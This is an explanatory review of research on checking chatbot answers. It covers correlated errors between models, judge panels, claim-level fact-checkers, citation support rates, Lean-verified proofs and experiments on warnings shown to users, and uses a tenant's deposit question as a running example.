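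$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap that arises when, for example, both models have learned the same misconception.

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. This rate can't exceed 5%, because the better model rejects the other 95% of false claims. It reaches 5% if the weaker model also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, which is a correlation of about 0.69. At a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' yes-or-no answers, the rate is 2.1%, about four times the rate for independent errors.

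### Proving a shared error without knowing the answer

Calculating these rates requires ground truth, but Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove without it that two models share some errors. They ask each model whether "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" is true and, separately, whether "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" is true. Exactly one of these claims is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore a lower bound on the models' shared error.

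In one example, two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, with one true claim and one false claim in each pair. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both accept the true claim too. Someone who doesn't know the answers can see these six contradictions and be certain that the models share an error on at least 6% of the pairs.

The other four errors go undetected because the models' replies are consistent. On each of these pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. If the right answer were "larger" instead of "smaller", the same replies would be four correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the yes-or-no replies can raise the bound. The bound is therefore least useful for models that seldom contradict themselves.

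A tenant could try this by asking two chatbots, in separate conversations, whether the landlord may keep the whole deposit and whether the landlord must return all of it. A chatbot that says yes to both is unreliable on the question. Saying no to both doesn't show that it is unreliable, because the landlord may be allowed to keep only part of the deposit.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes too often. On three collections covering reading comprehension and film reviews, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The contradictions alone showed only that at least 2% to 11% were false. On simple factual statements, fewer than 3% of the jointly accepted claims were false.

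Half of the claims in the test were false, so the 37% is not an estimate for everyday use. If one claim in ten had been false and the models had accepted each kind of claim at the same rate as in the test, the figure would have been about 6% at most. The models also had to reply without reasoning first, which probably made them less accurate.

Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, helped very little. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes on the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The effect is so small because about half of the shared error came from the first term of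 the formula, which depends only on how accurate the two models are. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of the two models matters far more than whether they come from the same family.

### How often wrong answers match

Two models that are both wrong about a yes-or-no claim must agree, but when there are more possible answers, they can both be wrong and still disagree, which would alert the user. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and Hugging Face (349 models).

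In a small test of newer models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which skilled non-experts did little better than guessing. Ding accounted for the models' preferences for certain answer letters when estimating how often they would match by chance.

| Models compared | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
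|---|---|---|
| All pairs on Helm | 60% | 33% |
| All pairs on Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% |

Each of Ding's percentages is based on only 12 to 15 questions, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. But the models were fairly consistent on the questions where their wrong answers matched. When Ding repeated these questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer about 85% of the time and the Claude models about 78%.

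Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more matching errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This makes the two best chatbots less useful as checks on each other, although they also make fewer mistakes.

Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this. If a key is wrong, two models that give the right answer appear to share an error, and accurate models are the most likely to give that answer. On one of Ding's questions, all four models chose D although the key listed B. Ding suspects that a few of the questions are ambiguous or mislabeled.

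Shared errors also distort the ratings that judge models give. Kim and colleagues marked other models' answers using one model's answers as the key. Weaker models' scores were too high because their wrong answers counted as right when the key had the same mistake, while stronger models' scores were too low because their right answers counted as wrong when the key was wrong. A user who asks a weaker chatbot to check a stronger one may therefore get false alarms as well as false reassurance.

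### Panels of judges

If two models share many errors, one might hope that a larger panel would outvote them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences came from collections in which 100 people had judged each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's view as correct. A standard formula from survey research estimates how many independent votes a panel of $k$ judges is worth if the average correlation between their errors is $\bar r$:

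$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

On the main collection, the average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such judges can't raise the total above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, found much the same with seven models on four-option questions. In both studies, the panel's vote was rarely better than its best member:

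| Task | Judges | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (Kohli, main collection) | 9 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task, second collection (Kohli) | 9 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two replies is better? (Kohli) | 9 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Four-option questions (Nee and colleagues) | 7 | 2.6 | 88.6% | 95.3% |

In the study by Nee and colleagues, for 99.8% of the questions, at least one of the seven models was right, but voting often failed to pick the right answer.

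In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations outperformed every individual judge, even though correlated errors made the panel worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

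Whether the panel was unanimous may matter more to users than its verdict. On Kohli's main collection, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and split verdicts 63.1%. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Treating a split as a warning would flag about 90% of the panel's errors but also about 60% of its correct verdicts, for an AUROC of 0.65. Some of the errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs on which people disagree.

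Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, examines how accurate any method of choosing among models' answers could be. If every model is wrong on a question, no vote or selection rule can produce the right answer. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). Any method of choosing among their answers could therefore have been right on at most 94.8% of the problems.

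The correlations between pairs of models do not determine this limit. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, with no correlation between any two of them. The third could be wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, in which case all three fail together on 25% of the questions. It could also be wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, in which case all three never fail together.

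The form of the question also matters. Chen compared 52 models on 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions, and for every question at least one model was right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, every model failed on 10 of them (12.7%). With four options, some model in a large group will probably pick the right one by luck. Chatbot users usually don't supply options, so the 12.7% figure is closer to their situation. But models that all fail on an open question may still give different wrong answers, which would warn the user.

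### When agreement is a good sign

The best case for asking several models comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Liu had one model, Qwen3-235B, write 12 solutions to each problem, then compared ways of choosing among them. One way was to have a single model score the solutions. Another was to have models from different families (Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi) each solve the problem once, without seeing the solutions or each other's work, and then choose the answer most of them reached.

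The panel did better than the single-model checker on all seven benchmarks, though one difference was too small to be reliable. It chose correctly 72.6% of the time on olympiad mathematics, compared with 62.2% for the single-model checker, and 35.9% of the time on GPQA, compared with 26.3%. It also generally beat a majority vote among the 12 original solutions, which tend to repeat the same model's mistakes.

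Four models agreed on 85% of 500 competition mathematics problems, and their shared answer was right 99.5% of the time. Unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The last two figures may be too low. Liu's panel got only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, while Chen measured 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, so something in Liu's setup may have lowered the models' scores.

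Liu explains the difference between subjects with a simple mathematical model of unanimous errors, which occur when all the AI models are wrong and make the same mistake. Suppose four models all fail on the same 10% of questions. If each has a 30% chance of making the most common mistake when it fails, they unanimously give that wrong answer on $0.1 \times 0.3^4$, or about 0.08%, of questions. If the chance is 90%, this rises to 6.6%. A failed calculation can produce almost any number, so wrong answers in mathematics vary widely. In science, Liu found models following the same convention, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

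These results are compatible with those of Kohli and Nee, partly because the comparisons differ. Liu's panel beat a model grading its own solutions, whereas the other panels lost to their best member. Liu acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability. Chen found the same for groups of three, whose majority vote on hard questions was on average 10 points less accurate than their best member. When Chen combined different models of similar quality, the combination beat repeated answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points.

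A panel is therefore most useful when its members are about equally good and a wrong answer could take many forms. Agreement is weaker evidence when a question has only two simple answers, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit. A notice period could be any number of days, but several chatbots may still give the same wrong figure if many websites repeat an outdated one.

### Weighting models without correct answers

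A vote would work better if more reliable models counted for more. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program to choose among the answers of three small models. The program was 4.6 points more accurate than the best of the three and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote, but training and tuning it required about 3,200 questions with known answers.

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers via Expertise-Weighting*, proposed an early method, FEWL, that does without them. It relies on the idea that recognizing a wrong answer is easier than knowing the right one. Suppose the question is what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds:

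1. A language model writes deliberately wrong answers, such as "Watermelon seeds are poisonous", and a corrected version of each, such as one saying that the seeds pose no threat of poisoning.
2. Several reference models answer the question. Each gets a score, which is its answer's closest similarity to a corrected version minus its closest similarity to a wrong one.
3. The scores become weights that add up to 1. If one model scores 0.5 and another −0.5, the weights are about 73% and 27%.
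4. The answer under test gets a higher rating the more it resembles the reference answers, with the heavily weighted ones counting most.

FEWL also includes a "laziness penalty" for giving the same answer to different questions on one topic. For example, a model may answer "red, green and blue" both when asked for the primary colors of traditional painting and when asked for those of a digital screen. The repetition suggests that it is reciting something associated with the topic.

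When GPT-4 supplied the reference answers, FEWL rated a correct answer above a hallucinated one 73% of the time, compared with 66% for measuring similarity to a single GPT-4 answer. Wei and colleagues used several answers from one model in this test to save time, so the result supports FEWL's weighting more than the use of different models. They also acknowledge that at least one reference model must have some knowledge of the subject. If all the reference models give the same wrong answer, the method will favor it.

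### What a second answer is worth to a lay user

Suppose a user puts 1,000 yes-or-no questions to two chatbots, of which the first gets 100 wrong and the second 50. The formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives the number that both get wrong, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Answers that agree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong | Disagreements | First chatbot wrong when they disagree |
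|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 860 | 0.6% | 140 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 21 | 893 | 2.4% | 107 | 73% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 950 | 5.3% | 50 | 100% |

If two chatbots contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. In the middle row, the first chatbot is wrong in 73% of the disagreements and the second in the other 27%. But a user who doesn't know which chatbot is better can't tell which answer to drop. The disagreement does show what to check. If one chatbot gives the tenant a notice period of 30 days and the other gives 60, the tenant can look up the notice period in the law.

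Agreement is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how correlated the chatbots' errors are, which the user cannot measure. In the middle row, agreement cuts the chance of an error from 10% to 2.4% for someone who started with the first chatbot, and from 5% to 2.4% for someone who started with the second. In the bottom row, an answer that both chatbots give is no more likely to be correct than the second chatbot's answer alone. Asking a third chatbot adds less than asking the second did, and a fourth adds less still.

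## Tests of checks against sources, calculations and proofs

A statute, a calculation or a formal proof can expose a mistake that chatbots all learned from the same web pages, because none of these depends on what the models learned. Asking more chatbots does little to expose such a mistake. Answers are also often easier to check than to find. But a lay user may still have to choose the source, understand it and notice what the answer left out.

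### Checking an answer claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote for a set of biographies mixed true and false information. They therefore split each biography into short claims, each containing one piece of information, and checked every claim against Wikipedia.

Most later checkers work in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant: "Your landlord must return the deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy. They may deduct the cost of damage if they send you an itemized list, and you can appeal to the housing tribunal." A checker takes four steps:

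1. It splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, for example by replacing "they" with "the landlord".
2. It searches for evidence on each claim, usually on the web.
3. It decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Under the rules in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), evidence supports a claim only if it states or clearly implies every part, including names, dates and numbers. A claim fails if the evidence contradicts any part.
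4. It combines the verdicts, for example into the share of claims that have support.

| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy | A government page that gives a limit of 21 days | Contradicted |
| The landlord may deduct the cost of damage if they send an itemized list | The same page, which allows this | Supported |
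| The tenant can appeal to the housing tribunal | Two articles about deposits that do not mention appeals | Cannot tell |

The score that Min and colleagues proposed for an answer $y$ is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

which is 1/3 here. A checker that left out the undecided claim would report 1/2. Both figures give every claim the same weight, although the tenant may care far more about the deadline than about the tribunal.

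One could instead warn the tenant whenever any claim fails, but answers with more claims would then cause more false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent, the tenant will get a warning for 43% of correct answers that contain 11 claims.

Min and colleagues had people check AI-written biographies of 183 individuals. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which searched the web, scored 71%. Both systems are long out of date, but the method is still used. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). *ElementCheck* (2026) describes how SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into claims, write web searches for each claim and judge the results.

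Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors before any search begins. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, had four people examine 451 claims that SAFE's method had extracted from chatbot answers. About 13% of the claims were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. One extracted claim kept the prediction that the price of gold would fall sharply but omitted the condition that people stopped wanting gold jewelry. In the tenant's case, a checker that dropped "if they send an itemized list" would be checking something the chatbot never wrote.

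### How accurate the checkers are

Automatic checkers do fairly well on biographies. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE agreed with the majority of three human checkers on 84% of 786 claims, and a newer method agreed on 89% with one search per claim instead of five. Min and colleagues report an error below 2% for their own automatic version, but that is the error in a model's overall score. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in that score, so the figure does not show how often the checker judges an individual claim correctly.

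Questions that people argue about online are harder. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to 85 questions based on misleading posts on Japanese social media. Professional annotators labeled the claims using government sites, newspapers and other vetted sources. Six models then tried to reproduce the labels with different amounts of help. The table gives their macro-F1, on which random guessing scores about 0.31:

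| What the model had to work with | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Four smaller open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.49 |
| The passage the annotators had relied on | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.75 |
| A long extract from that page | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.46–0.62 |

Outside evidence clearly helps, especially when somebody has already found the right passage. With the long extract, Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate of the six models, labeling 75% of the claims correctly. All six did worse on claims that directly answered the question than on background details, and Claude Sonnet 5 got 67% of these central claims right. One false central claim was that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. Only a quarter of the claims were central, so the overall figure mostly reflects accuracy on background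 details.

The smaller models also labeled far more claims as supported when they were given the whole answer around each claim. One of them labeled 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim, its date and the relevant passage, but 93% when also given the question and the full answer, apparently because it used the rest of the answer as evidence.

Specialist material is even harder to check. *Peerify* (2026) tests checkers on claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, and no checker got more than 38% of the 300 human-labeled claims right.

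*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well several open models read evidence when they do not have to search for it. The models judged 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. They received the fact-checkers' evidence, mixed with passages about other claims, and could not search for more. They had to label each claim "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information".

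A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, while one with 27 billion was right on 156. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the smaller model, with the passages in a different order each time, raised its total to 196. The larger model got fewer claims right mainly because it answered "not enough information" on about half of them. When it did give a verdict, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model.

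One claim said that a court had jailed two named men for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The fact-checkers and the smaller model accepted the claim, but the larger model did not. The larger model was right if evidence must support every part of a claim, so part of its low score comes from a disagreement about how strict a checker should be.

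Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the relevant evidence and left only the passages about other claims. The systems they tested still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Most of these verdicts were correct, perhaps because the models had learned the answer in training or one of the remaining passages happened to be relevant. But one system rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals based on a genuine quotation from an unrelated story, which mentioned a prank website called React 365. These were fairly small models with their reasoning switched off, so the best commercial models may do better.

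No checker could score 100% on such tests, because people disagree about the labels. In *NewsBench* (2026), agreement between experts judging claims in AI answers about the news was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students gave the same label to 73% of 200 claims, and a small GPT-5 model's labels matched each student's slightly more often than the students' labels matched each other.

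Agreement was much higher once somebody had found the evidence. Niwa and colleagues gave two more people 50 claims and the passages that the annotators had used, and both matched the original verdict on 94% of the claims. So a tenant may need more help finding the right paragraph than reading it, although a statute is harder to read than most of the pages in that test.

### Whether citations exist and support the answer

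AI search and research tools attach links to their answers, but these links can mislead users in several ways. The source may not exist, it may exist but not contain the claim, or it may contain the claim and be wrong.

**Invented sources** come mostly from models that answer from memory. Earlier studies cited in *BizSage* (2026) found that such models invented between 14% and 95% of their references. Research tools that look sources up invent far fewer. *BizSage* introduces a tool of the same name and reports that none of the tool's 894 references were invented. Two rival tools invented five and two references, but about 40% of the real references from one of them came from unrelated fields.

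A user can usually expose an invented source by searching for its title, but recognizing a name is not enough. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes false references as recombinations of real bibliographic details, so an author the user has heard of may appear with a paper they never wrote. (Lawyers have submitted invented cases to courts in this way, as the recorded incidents show.)

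Automatic audits of references can be wrong too. The first version of that paper reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research did not lead to a source. A reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown, and the re-audit traced the figure to errors in the checking software.

**Real sources that do not support the claim** are much more common in answers from research tools. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research up to 130 questions on the web and write reports with links. Software tested whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim attached to it. The table shows five of the models:

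| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models confuse their sources when they have to combine many.

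The figures may be low partly because of how the researchers counted. They applied a link at the end of a passage to every sentence before it without its own link, and counted uncertain cases as failures. An unsupported claim can also be true. Another evaluation, cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), found support for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. All these models have successors, which may cite more accurately.

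**Poor sources that do support the claim** would pass every test in the table. The fringe chatbots that Collins and colleagues built would do well on these tests, since the viXra papers exist, are on topic and contain the bad physics. To guard against this, Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from certain kinds of organization and a list of approved websites, and excluded blogs. They admit that this can't distinguish a good page from a bad one on the same site. A tenant has no such list, and a letting agency's advice page may look as official as the housing ministry's.

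### What remains for the user to do

Even if the chatbot links to the right section of the housing law, the tenant still has to understand it. The section may allow deductions for damage "beyond fair wear and tear", and whether a worn carpet qualifies may depend on court rulings that the section does not include.

The tenant also needs to know whether the text is current. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, for example with a new regulation, so they attached a date to every verdict. An outdated answer can pass a check against an old version of the law. A careful user would check the date on the page and look for later amendments, but has to know that these may appear in a separate document.

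Omissions are the hardest to notice, because a checker can only check claims that are in the answer. Suppose tenants lose their right to the deposit unless they send the landlord a new address. If a chatbot leaves this out, all its claims may be true and the tenant may still lose the money. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by giving less information. *VeriFact* also measures coverage, by comparing an answer with a long list of relevant facts from other models or from people. The list can reveal omissions, but somebody has to compile it, and it won't include facts that all the contributors overlooked.

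Thorough checking is also expensive. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim, or about $85 for an average answer with 11 claims. The annotators had about nine candidate pages per claim but still could neither confirm nor refute about a third of the claims that were factual enough to check. Most users will have to limit their checking to one or two claims that matter to their decision, and the tenant would do best to start with the deadline.

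### Comparing dates and numbers by rule

Checking some details does not require a language model. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a system for writing damage reports on medical devices. Ordinary software compares each date, number and identifier in the report with the information that the user supplied. It accepts "2024-11-03" and "03.11.2024" as the same date and flags a serial number that differs by one character. For free text, the system relies on a measure of similarity in meaning. It detected over 83% of the hallucinated dates, numbers and identifiers and 72% of the invented free text.

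A similar program could check the dates and figures in a summary of a lease against the lease itself, though not against the law.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strongest outside check. People, and now AI models, can write definitions, statements and proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result. Until recently, translating a proof into Lean took a great deal of expert work. Any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now do it for their own papers, according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026).

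In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. A complete Lean proof would normally have exposed such an error, because the faulty step would have failed the check.

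Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions. Someone must still judge whether that statement is the one people wanted. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A careless version in Lean might be

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

This looks right, but in Lean $\mathbb{N}$ includes zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The statement is therefore false.

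People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more likely to mislead. Fermat proved the case where the exponent is 4, which also covers every multiple of 4. If a formal statement included only those exponents, Lean would rightly accept a proof of it, and a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" might think the whole theorem had been proved.

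Xena found a similar gap in OpenAI's release. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it had, but a reader who assumed so because the paper came with Lean code would have been mistaken.

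Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups catalogs the building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure, and Axiom Math's Lean proof of it relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. In November, Xena had not yet come across anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the catalog's most unusual groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a mistake in the catalog would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

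Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The mathematician behind the Xena post ran out of memory compiling it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people will have to rely on someone else to confirm that a proof this large passes.

The kernel can also have bugs. After AI agents helped to expose some in August 2026, Lean's developers added four more checkers, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One comes with a formal proof that it is consistent. Another is a translation of that checker into a different programming language, so a fault in one language's tools is unlikely to affect both.

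### Programs that pass their tests

Running a program is a weaker check than proving something about it. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with those expected, so it can miss errors on other inputs. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, wrong programs could pass every test that a human judge wrote. Leangineering acknowledges this limit in *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026), which describes a web application. Leangineering counts the application as correct if it passes two official sets of tests, while Lean proofs cover only a few of its properties.

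A proof can cover every possible input. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program. The new code passed its tests, and the AI then proved it correct for all inputs.

But "correct" again means that the code satisfies a formal statement. For a compression program, a natural requirement is that unpacking a packed file gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement, and a proof checker would accept a proof of that. To rule it out, somebody has to notice that the statement doesn't require the packed file to be smaller.

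A tenant might ask a chatbot for a program that works out the interest a landlord owes on a deposit. For $1,200 at 2% a year over 18 months, the program gives $36, and the tenant gets the same result on a calculator. If the law grants interest only for the time after the first year, the right amount is $12. The program would pass any test the tenant thought of, because the tenant would work out the expected results with the same wrong rule.

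## Experiments on showing warnings, confidence and sources to users

Even a perfect detector can't help a tenant who ignores its warnings. A warning can also do harm if it makes the tenant so wary that they also reject right answers. An experiment on warnings therefore has to record how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones.

If a study counts only the wrong answers users follow, it can't show whether they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just trust the chatbot less. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong. One user reads that chatbots make mistakes and rejects a random fifth of the answers, including 10 wrong ones and 190 right ones. Another user rejects the answers flagged by the detector from the earlier worked example, of which 40 are wrong and 95 are right. Both users now follow fewer wrong answers, but the first is no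 better at telling which answers are wrong.

The AUROC of their decisions is 0.5 for the first user and 0.85 for the second. AUROC here is the average of the share of right answers followed and the share of wrong answers rejected.

### General warnings

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same for every answer, so it doesn't show which ones are wrong. It can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only by getting them to check, or to use what they already know.

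Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, found a benefit of this kind. They had GPT-3.5 answer general questions, such as what color the sun is when seen from space, either correctly, with a subtle fabrication (the sun is pale violet) or with a blatant one (space agencies have been hiding that it is neon green). They showed the questions and answers to 419 US adults, who each rated 18 answers for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might be inaccurate.

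| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Errors detected, no warning | Errors detected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Blatant fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning did not lower ratings of correct answers, so it did more than reduce trust in general. But the improvement was small, and people who saw the warning still missed about two thirds of the subtle errors. Participants had no special training, though an error such as a violet sun takes little knowledge to doubt. Nahar and colleagues note that motivation helps only people who also have the ability or knowledge to spot an error. The researchers also asked everyone to rate accuracy, so even people who saw no warning were looking for mistakes.

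In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a prominent warning on 186 fourth-year medical students and found no effect. The students diagnosed three written cases, choosing between two diagnoses each time. They then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. They changed their minds 15.9% of the time when the explanation came with the warning and 15.3% of the time when it didn't.

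These students were not lay users, and the cases were designed to fit both diagnoses. The trial therefore measures how much the students relied on the advice, but not whether they could tell good advice from bad. A warning also had little room to lower their trust, since they gave the advice about half the weight that people give an adviser in similar experiments. The result is less definite than the title suggests, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of students change their minds without a warning, the true figure with one could be from about 8% to 32%.

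*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of a warning that lowered trust without improving judgment. Its two experiments, with 1,223 Americans, used misleading articles written by ChatGPT in favor of trickle-down economics, a topic that most people have heard of but do not know in detail. ChatGPT's usual notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", changed neither people's trust in AI nor the article's influence on their reasoning. A longer warning before the article, which explained that AI systems pick up biases and invent facts, lowered trust in AI but did not reliably reduce the article's influence. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers knew too little economics to find the flaws.

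In the second experiment, some people read a correction after the article. It said that the article's evidence was largely incorrect and summarized the criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence, and when people read both the correction and the earlier passage, the article had no detectable influence. The correction alone was not reliably better than the passage alone. But writing the correction required knowing that the article was wrong. Spearing and colleagues also didn't test an accurate article on the subject, so their results can't show whether the warnings would have made people dismiss good arguments too.

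### Explanations and sources

In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the participants were much closer to a tenant asking about the law. The researchers picked 12 yes-or-no and either-or questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They then gave 308 US adults eight answers each from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants never learned which. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both:

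| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.45 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.48 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.53 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.52 |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often, as appropriate reliance requires, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction for wrong answers. The best AUROC was only 0.53, partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which the wrong answer tends to look more plausible.

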